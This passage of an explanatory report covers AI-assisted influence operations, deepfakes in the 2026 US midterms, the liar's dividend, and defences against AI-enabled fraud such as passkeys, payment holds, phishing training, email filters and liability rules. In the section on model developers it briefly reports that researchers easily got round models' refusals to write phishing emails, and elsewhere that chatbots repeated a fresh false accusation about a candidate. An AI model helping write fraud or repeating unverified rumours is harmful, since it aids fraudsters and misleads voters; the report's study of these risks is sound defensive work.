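Some operations reach readers by getting their articles into real news outlets. A Russian operation placed articles on African news sites, many of them under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a scholar with a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found his name on 53 articles but no credible evidence that he existed. The operation had little success on social media. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an October 2026 OpenAI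 report that Iranian operatives had tried to place almost 100 invented stories under the names of seven imaginary reporters. Legitimate outlets published some of them.

These operations use social engineering to deceive editors. A small newspaper that needs free articles may not check a contributor's degree, and AI can write the contributor's biography and steadily produce competent articles. Publication shows that the editors were deceived, but not that the articles changed any reader's mind.

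### Could AI personas fake a consensus?

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science* in January 2026, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues argued that an operator with AI could reach many people without a popular account. One operator could run thousands of AI personas, each with a lasting identity and a memory of past conversations. The personas would join online communities, coordinate with each other, test different messages and keep those that worked.

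The argument depends on social proof rather than eloquence. If 30 of the 40 accounts in a local discussion group oppose a new railway, a newcomer may conclude that the town opposes it, even if one operator controls 25 of those 30. Real supporters of the railway may then keep quiet, which makes the false majority look even larger.

Some parts of this threat already exist. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two operations that probably originated in China. In one, users posed as Americans from various backgrounds and complained that data centres were raising household electricity bills. They asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins on several platforms, and one of their reports discussed building believable long-term personas that would interact with each other.

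Most of the posts OpenAI found from both operations had little or no engagement, and OpenAI gave the activity the lowest rating on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads. OpenAI has a commercial interest in the debate about data centres and was itself a target of false claims from a linked network, so it had no obvious reason to play down the threat. It also acknowledged that the operators were exploiting real concerns shared by many Americans.

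A persona without followers cannot make an opinion look popular on X because nobody sees its posts, but on a discussion forum anyone who opens a thread sees the replies. In 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich admitted that they had secretly run AI accounts on the Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments over several months, sometimes posing as a trauma counsellor or a survivor of sexual assault. This shows that AI personas can take part in a real community for that long, but the researchers did not test whether they could create a false majority.

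Pretending to be human may add little to a chatbot's persuasiveness in a one-to-one argument. In the 2025 study by Chen, Kalla and colleagues, the chatbot was equally persuasive whether it said it was a person or an AI. A fake human persona would therefore be useful to an operator mainly because it would be counted as one more member of the public.

The operations found so far are evidence against the claim that AI personas are already creating a false sense of consensus on a large scale, but they are a biased sample. OpenAI can catch only people who use its models, and the Chinese police effort also ran models of its own. A successful network of personas would also be hard to detect, because it would look like ordinary people agreeing with each other. Experiments would provide better evidence if they added known numbers of AI personas to a community whose members had consented, then measured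 how the members' beliefs about majority opinion changed.

### The 2026 midterms

American campaigns used AI on a large scale before the midterms, often without disclosing it. Xinhua reports that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found that more than $137 million had been spent on 220 AI-generated advertisements, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 election cycle. The project thought this figure was almost certainly too low because AI is hard to detect. Most of the advertisements came from Republican campaigns and showed Democratic opponents in invented scenes, according to Walker's *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads* (2026).

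One advertisement showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate, laughing at cards that read "Death to America". A viewer who takes the scene for real footage has been deceived, even if the sponsor's name is on the screen. But the $137 million figure doesn't measure the effect on votes, and campaigns would presumably have spent much of that money on other advertisements anyway.

Foreign operations also used deepfakes. On 20 October, a day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate nominee, of misconduct. More than 850,000 people viewed it in its first day, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. X then suspended the account that posted it. Researchers traced the video to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group that had made a similar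 false accusation against Tim Walz, the Democratic vice-presidential candidate, in 2024. MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026) describes videos about two Democratic Senate candidates that misused real people's names and photographs.

The Talarico video reached far more people than the Chinese posts, so covert operations sometimes reach an audience. However, not every viewer lived in Texas, and people can watch a video without believing the accusation.

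The video's false claim could also reach voters through chatbots. The next morning, the monitoring company NewsGuard asked several AI tools whether Talarico had faced such an accusation. Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the claim, and AI Overview cited pages that did not mention it. No reliable source had yet published a rebuttal. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rumour has probably already heard it and wants to know whether it is true, so a wrong answer is particularly harmful.

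The tools did better with older falsehoods and routine questions. Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, found that chatbots consistently disputed established election conspiracy theories. In tests by Kevin Greene of Princeton University, chatbots answered most questions about when, where and how to vote correctly about 92 to 95 per cent of the time, but were less accurate in Spanish. A deceiver therefore has the best chance of succeeding with a new claim in the last days before a vote.

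Election officials may also have had less help responding. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier*, reports that cooperation between the federal government, the states and industry had weakened before the midterms. That would have made it harder to answer any false claim quickly, whether or not AI had produced it.

### Denying genuine recordings

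Convincing fakes also help politicians who want to deny something real. If 2 of every 100 damaging recordings are fake, a voter can safely dismiss a politician's claim that "that isn't me", but if 40 are fake, the voter has reason to consider the claim, even when it is a lie. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the liar's dividend.

Politicians have made such denials. In August 2024 Trump falsely claimed that Harris's campaign had used AI to create the crowd in a photograph of her rally in Detroit. In September 2025 he said that a video of a bag flying out of a White House window was probably AI-generated, although the White House had already said it showed a contractor doing maintenance. He added that if something really bad happened, he might just blame AI.

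Thousands of people attended the rally and many filmed it, so anyone could check the claim about the photograph. A denial should work better when the only evidence is a single recording, such as one of a private conversation.

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024), the main study of whether denials work, reports five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of a real scandal involving a politician, and some then read the politician's statement dismissing the story as misinformation. Among participants who had read about the scandal, the false denial raised support for the politician and worked better than an apology or silence. It generally did not help when participants had watched a video of the politician's words.

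The studies support the liar's dividend for written reports but not for video, where deepfakes ought to matter most. The video result may be out of date, because the experiments took place before realistic AI video became widely available. Viewers who have since seen many convincing fakes may find a denial easier to believe.

Voters who want to check a politician's denial will get little help from a chatbot. Most of the chatbots that Ahmed and colleagues tested could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had produced the material themselves. The voice-clone experiments showed that people are unreliable judges too, even when no politician has encouraged them to doubt what they hear.

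## Defences and how well they work

Some defences work even when the victim believes everything the fraudster says, so more convincing text and voices do not weaken them. Others depend on a person or program noticing the deception, which gets harder as the fakes improve.

### Logins that users cannot give away

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) call a login method phishing-resistant if it keeps secrets from an impostor "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant", the person logging in. Passwords fail this test because a user can type one into a fake page. Six-digit codes also fail, because the fake page can immediately pass them to the genuine site.

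The best-known phishing-resistant method is the passkey. When Hanne creates one at her bank, her phone generates a pair of matching cryptographic keys. The private key stays on the phone or in an encrypted store that her devices share, and the bank receives only the public key. At each login the bank sends a new random number, the phone signs it with the private key, and the bank checks the signature with the public key.

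Each passkey works for only one site, and the browser sends the phone the address of the site requesting the login. If Hanne follows a link to a perfect copy of the bank's page at a misspelt address, the phone won't sign the login request, even if she is convinced the page is genuine. She can't read the key out to a caller either, because she has never seen it. In *An Analysis of Attack Vectors Against FIDO2 Authentication*, Berladskyy and Aßmuth (2026) reviewed the known attacks on passkeys and concluded that passkeys largely resist phishing as claimed, since successful attacks take substantial effort and resources.

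A more common statistic, that multi-factor authentication can block over 99% of attacks on accounts, is weaker evidence that it stops deception. Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025) cites this figure in recommending the method, which asks for at least two kinds of proof of identity. But more than 97% of those attacks are password attacks, mostly guessing in bulk, according to The Record's *Microsoft warns of a 32% surge in identity hacks*. Suppose that 970 of 1,000 attacks guess passwords and the other 30 deceive someone. A login method that stopped all the guessing but only 20 of the deceptions would still block 99% of the attacks.

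Passkeys protect only the sites that offer them. *State of Passkey Authentication in the Wild* (Bhardwaj and Sastry, 2026) found support on 9,397 of the 100,000 most popular websites, although the crawler could not examine about 22,000 of the sites. Many of the 9,397 support passkeys only by letting users sign in through a company, such as Google, that accepts them. Most sites also keep the password as an alternative, so a fraudster can ignore the passkey and ask for the password.

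Attackers can also get around login protections through account recovery. People lose their phones, so every employer needs a way to let them back in, and usually someone at a help desk has to decide whether a caller is genuine. The FBI's *Scattered Spider* (2023), an advisory that American, British, Canadian and Australian agencies updated in July 2025, describes a criminal group that specialises in this. Its members phone a help desk posing as an employee and persuade staff to reset the password and move the employee's second login step to a device the group controls. They often make several calls, using the first only to learn what the help desk asks for.

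The advisory still recommends phishing-resistant logins, which at least force attackers to take this harder route. Employers can make it harder still if they reset an account only after calling the employee back on a number already on file, or after a manager has confirmed the request in person. Recognising the caller's voice is no longer a safe check. NIST bars voice comparison for logging in, and treats login codes sent over the telephone network as a restricted method whose risks an organisation must assess and accept. Such codes are risky partly because criminals can persuade a phone company to transfer a victim's number to their own SIM card.

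A passkey also gives no protection once the right person has logged in. It would not have stopped the trojan that Axios's maintainer installed during a fake meeting, and it would not stop Hanne from paying a false invoice.

### Slower payments and second channels

Payment limits reduce the loss from a successful deception. If an employee can send no more than €5,000 a day to a new account, a fraudster posing as a supplier must keep her deceived for four days to steal €20,000. If she phones the real supplier on the second day, the firm loses at most €10,000.

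Delaying a payment gives the victim or the bank time to reconsider before the money moves. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 extra hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. Holds are most useful against frauds that depend on panic. A hold might have done little for the Arup employee, who kept making transfers for about a week, and would do less for a romance scam victim who has spent two months falling in love with the scammer.

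Singapore has gone further for such victims. Since July 2025, its police have been able to order banks to restrict the account of a person who is probably being scammed and refuses to believe it. The restriction can last up to 30 days at first. The power overrides an adult's decision about their own money, which is a drawback even if the police are nearly always right.

Out-of-band verification, such as Hanne's call to the number in her files, can expose a false message even when the recipient believes it. It fails if she takes the number from the message itself, if the fraudster has also taken over the second channel, or if the person she reaches has been deceived too. It also fails when nobody makes the call, so fraudsters insist on secrecy and haste. A firm can reduce that risk by requiring the check for every change of bank details and having a second employee release the payment. The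 fraudster then has to deceive two people, one of whom may never have seen his messages.

The evidence for these checks comes mostly from individual cases. The operations department of the New York investment firm stopped a $2.85 million payment that a deceived employee had already authorised. Such cases show that a second check can work, but not how often, because companies rarely publicise the frauds they stop and the cases that reach the police are the ones where the checks failed.

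### Training people to notice

Most large employers send their staff simulated phishing emails and show a training page to anyone who clicks. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, an American hospital system. Each employee received one simulated email a month for eight months between January and October 2023.

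The researchers randomly divided the staff into five groups. In the control group, people who clicked saw only an error page. In the other four, they saw a static page of advice or an interactive exercise, either general or adapted to the email that had just fooled them. Across all the emails, the trained groups' click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's.

The subject of the email mattered far more than the training, as a selection of the results shows.

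| Subject of the email | Control group clicked | The four trained groups clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.3–9.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| Change to vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

An attacker who switched from the first subject to the last would gain far more clicks than the training prevented. Clicking was also widespread, with 56% of the staff clicking at least once over the eight months.

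The 1.7-point figure may understate how much training helps the people who receive it, because only those who clicked saw the training page. About 10% clicked in a typical month, so most members of the trained groups had received no training in the early months. But the average across all staff is what matters to an employer deciding whether to buy such a programme.

Employees who saw the training page seldom read it. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who finished an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later phishing email than those who received one but didn't finish it. The exercise may have taught them something, or conscientious people may be more likely to finish exercises and less likely to click. Ho and colleagues lean towards the first explanation because people who finished a static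 page did no better afterwards. But finishing a static page takes only a click at the bottom, so doing so may not indicate conscientiousness in the same way.

The hospital's compulsory yearly security course was less effective. Employees who had completed it in the past month clicked about as often as those who had last done so more than a year earlier.

Other large studies also cast doubt on anti-phishing training. *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) studied 12,511 people at an American financial technology firm and concluded that the training was ineffective. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 simulated phishing campaigns that an American university sent to 19,341 staff between 2016 and 2020. It estimates that clicking and then seeing the training page made a person 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points more likely to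 click next time, perhaps because nothing bad had happened.

That does not show that the page itself did harm. Everyone who clicked saw a page, so the researchers could not compare them with people who clicked and saw nothing, a comparison the hospital trial did make. They did find that the increase largely disappeared when the page explained how a message plays on emotions or mental shortcuts, or urged people to report suspicious emails.

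Getting staff to report suspicious emails may be a better goal than perfect vigilance. In Hydari and colleagues' data, staff reported only 5.6% of the simulated emails. But if an attacker sends the same email to 200 people, about 11 would report it at that rate, and a security team may need only one report to remove the email from everyone's inbox. This protection weakens when AI writes a different message to each person, because a report about one may not help the team find the others, and it disappears when the attacker writes to only one person.

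The hospital and university emails all came from templates written for large groups. None of these studies shows how well training prepares people for messages that a model has tailored to them.

### Automatic detection

A filter can check every email equally thoroughly, and a language model can assess whether a message makes sense as well as whether it contains a known malicious link. In the paper reporting the 2024 phishing test, Heiding and colleagues also gave 381 emails to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model that had written their phishing emails. It flagged 353 of the 363 phishing emails (97%) and none of the 18 legitimate ones.

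Detection depended heavily on the model. GPT-4o flagged only 15% of the AI-written emails that the researchers prepared for real people, and wrongly flagged two of the 18 legitimate emails. Models caught more when asked whether an email was suspicious than when asked what it was for.

Claude's 97% detection rate would probably be lower in an ordinary inbox. It caught all 301 of the AI-written emails, which made up most of the 363 phishing emails in the test. Its ten misses were all among the 53 everyday phishing emails, of which it caught 81%. Some of these dated from 2007 and may have been in Claude's training data, but that should have made them easier to recognise.

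Claude often gave the sender's address as a reason for suspicion. It could do so because the researchers were not writing from the accounts of people the recipients knew. An email from a supplier's hijacked account would come from the right address, and the bank account number might be the only false detail in it.

The larger uncertainty is about false alarms, because the test included only 18 legitimate emails. A filter that wrongly flagged 15% of legitimate emails would still have about a one in 20 chance of letting all 18 through (0.85^18 ≈ 0.05), so the test cannot rule out a false-alarm rate of up to about 15%.

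Suppose a firm receives 6,000 emails a week, of which 60 are phishing. A filter that catches 97% of the phishing emails flags about 58. How useful its warnings are also depends on how many of the 5,940 legitimate emails it flags.

| False-alarm rate | Honest emails flagged | Phishing emails flagged | Share of warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 891 | 58 | 6% |
| 1% | 59 | 58 | 50% |
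| 0.1% | 6 | 58 | 91% |

If the filter wrongly flagged 15% of legitimate emails, each employee at a sixty-person firm would get about 15 false warnings a week and would soon learn to ignore them. If the filter blocked those emails instead, the firm would lose orders and invoices. To show with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is below 0.1%, researchers would need to test about 3,000 legitimate emails without a false alarm.

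Screening emails is affordable. Heiding and colleagues put the price at $3 to $9 per 1,000 emails, or $18 to $54 a week for Hanne's firm, and estimate that most of the models they considered would already prevent more losses than they cost to run. But defenders have to install the filter, set its threshold and deal with its mistakes, whereas an attacker can use a new model the day it comes out.

Attackers can also move to a channel that the filter does not cover. Paubox's *Teams vishing attempts hit ten times last year's baseline* (2026) summarises figures from Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026). Microsoft detected 2.7 billion phishing emails in April 2026 and 2.4 billion in June. Over the same months, malicious calls through its Teams software rose by about two-thirds, to nearly ten times the level of mid-2025. Better detection of calls could explain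 some of the rise, and the figures do not show that the same criminals moved from email to calls. Still, a company that protects only its email is exposed to a growing number of these calls. Message filters also miss slow, friendly frauds, as the tests on romance-baiting dialogues showed.

### What model developers can do

Developers train their models to refuse requests for fraudulent messages, with limited success. Heiding and colleagues easily got round the refusals of the models they used in 2024, and the models never refused their requests for reconnaissance on a named person. Refusal training often works less well when a model acts as an agent with tools, and researching someone before writing to them also has legitimate uses, such as in sales.

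A deeper difficulty is that a fraudulent email may differ from an honest one only in intent. A furniture supplier's bookkeeper and the fraudster writing to Hanne might both ask a model for a polite note telling customers that the supplier has changed banks. A model that writes such notes will sometimes help a thief, but refusing them all would annoy thousands of honest businesses. Training a model not to invent facts or coerce people, as in the courtroom experiments, does not solve this, because the model cannot tell that the fraudster's bank details are false.

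Developers can detect misuse more easily from an account's whole history than from a single request. A user who writes as six different lawyers in one afternoon looks suspicious even if each letter is harmless. Investigations of this kind exposed the romance and recovery scams that OpenAI named Date Bait and False Witness, and let the company ban the accounts. The drawback is that the developer has to examine what its customers write.

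Developers cannot see what banned users do next, so it is unclear how much bans reduce fraud. OpenAI acknowledges that the people it catches combine AI with ordinary tools such as websites, and may use different models at different stages of an operation. The campaign against Sanae Takaichi went ahead after ChatGPT refused to plan it.

The closest measurement of how well bans work comes from Tycoon2FA, a criminal service that sells and rents out ready-made phishing kits. Europol and its partners disrupted part of its infrastructure in early March 2026, and activity tied to it fell by 15% that month, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Flagged 8.3B Phishing Emails in Q1 as QR Codes, CAPTCHAs Rise*. Similar methods were meanwhile spreading to other kits. Banning users from an AI model may also only move them elsewhere, though even moving takes them time.

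Bans cannot stop people from using open-weight models, because the developers publish the trained parameters and anyone can run a copy on their own computer without an account. Nobody can recall the copies or monitor what they write, and users can retrain them to remove refusals. The best commercial models may be more capable, but the phishing studies suggest that fraudsters rarely need them. In the Braunschweig test, messages written by small models on a single local computer got clicks from 10% of recipients.

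Some developers also set thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they promise extra safeguards. OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion as a risk, and the company rated o1 "medium", which still allowed the model's release. The April 2025 version stopped tracking persuasion and left it to usage rules and investigations. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most powerful models should assess.

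These thresholds concern very large harms, such as changing the beliefs of whole populations or of powerful decision-makers, so ordinary fraud may never trigger one. A test of how persuasive a model is will also miss the danger from a model that is only adequately persuasive but costs almost nothing to run. In the phishing calculations, that low cost was the main source of profit.

### Laws against the deceiver

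Fraud was illegal long before AI, so most of the newer rules matter mainly because of who they apply to. In February 2024, shortly after the fake Biden call in New Hampshire, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on telephone calls. Automated calls that use them therefore generally need the recipient's prior consent.

The rule has more force against political consultants, marketers and other callers based in the United States than against criminals in scam compounds, who will not ask for consent and may be beyond the reach of American courts. Callers in the United States can also be penalised under older rules that do not depend on whether a voice is synthetic. The FCC used such rules to fine Steve Kramer, who arranged the Biden calls, $6 million for disguising the number they came from. A phone company that carried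 the calls agreed to pay $1 million for failing to verify the caller properly.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. It also bans systems that harm people by exploiting weaknesses due to age, disability or poverty. Companies that break these bans face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Heiding and colleagues argue that AI phishing of the kind they tested conflicts with three of the Act's eight prohibitions.

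The ban adds little to the prison sentence an anonymous fraudster already risks. It could matter more to a legitimate company whose sales chatbot has learned to mislead customers, because it covers a system's effect as well as its purpose. But a regulator would have to show that the chatbot seriously impaired customers' ability to make an informed decision and was likely to cause significant harm. A false remark about a soft silicone watch case would be unlikely to meet that standard.

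The Act also contains disclosure rules, set to apply from August 2026. Developers must make sure people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious, and must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that software can detect. People who publish deepfakes must label them. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market more time to add the marks.

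Fraudsters will not label their own fakes, but if developers of commercial voice-cloning products build marks into the audio, those marks could help a bank or phone company recognise a cloned voice. Voices made with software whose developer ignores the marking rule will not carry them. If people come to rely on labels, they may also trust an unlabelled fake more.

### Who pays for the loss

Liability rules give banks and other companies a financial reason to stop fraudsters, even those the law cannot reach. Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to refund most victims of deceptive bank transfers, up to £85,000 per claim. The sender's bank and the recipient's bank each pay half. Making the recipient's bank pay is important because fraudsters need accounts to receive the money, and the banks that provide those accounts used to have little to lose.

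The scheme covers only individuals, charities and very small businesses, so a British firm the size of Hanne's, with sixty employees, would get nothing from it. It also covers only transfers within the United Kingdom to an account that someone else controls. A romance-baiting victim who moves savings to his own account at a cryptocurrency exchange, and then sends the currency to a fake platform, is therefore not covered.

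Refunds may make customers careless, as critics worry, but they are more likely to make banks block or delay more honest payments. The scheme lets banks refuse refunds to customers who were grossly negligent, and most people would want to avoid being defrauded even if they expected their money back. A refund also shifts the loss from the customer to the bank without preventing the fraud, so the amount refunded doesn't measure how many frauds the rules have stopped.

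Since December 2024, banks and phone companies in Singapore have had to cover certain phishing losses if they neglected specific duties, such as sending transaction alerts or imposing a 12-hour wait after someone activates a new digital security token. Phishing losses later fell by about two-thirds, but Singapore introduced several other measures against scams at around the same time, so it is unclear how much of the fall, if any, the liability rules caused. The rules don't cover payments that victims knowingly made, which excludes most investment and romance scams.

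American law makes a similar distinction. A bank must usually refund a consumer for an electronic transfer someone else made with a stolen password, but generally not for one the consumer was tricked into making, so the loss from deception usually falls on the victim rather than the bank.

Liability for online platforms is newer. Australia passed a law in February 2025 that allows its government to impose anti-scam duties on social media companies, as well as banks and phone companies, with fines of about A$50 million for serious failures. EU negotiators agreed in November 2025 that platforms should compensate payment firms for refunds to customers if the platform knew about fraudulent content and failed to remove it. Date Bait and False Witness found victims through social media advertising, and a platform can refuse a scammer's advertisement whether or not AI wrote it.
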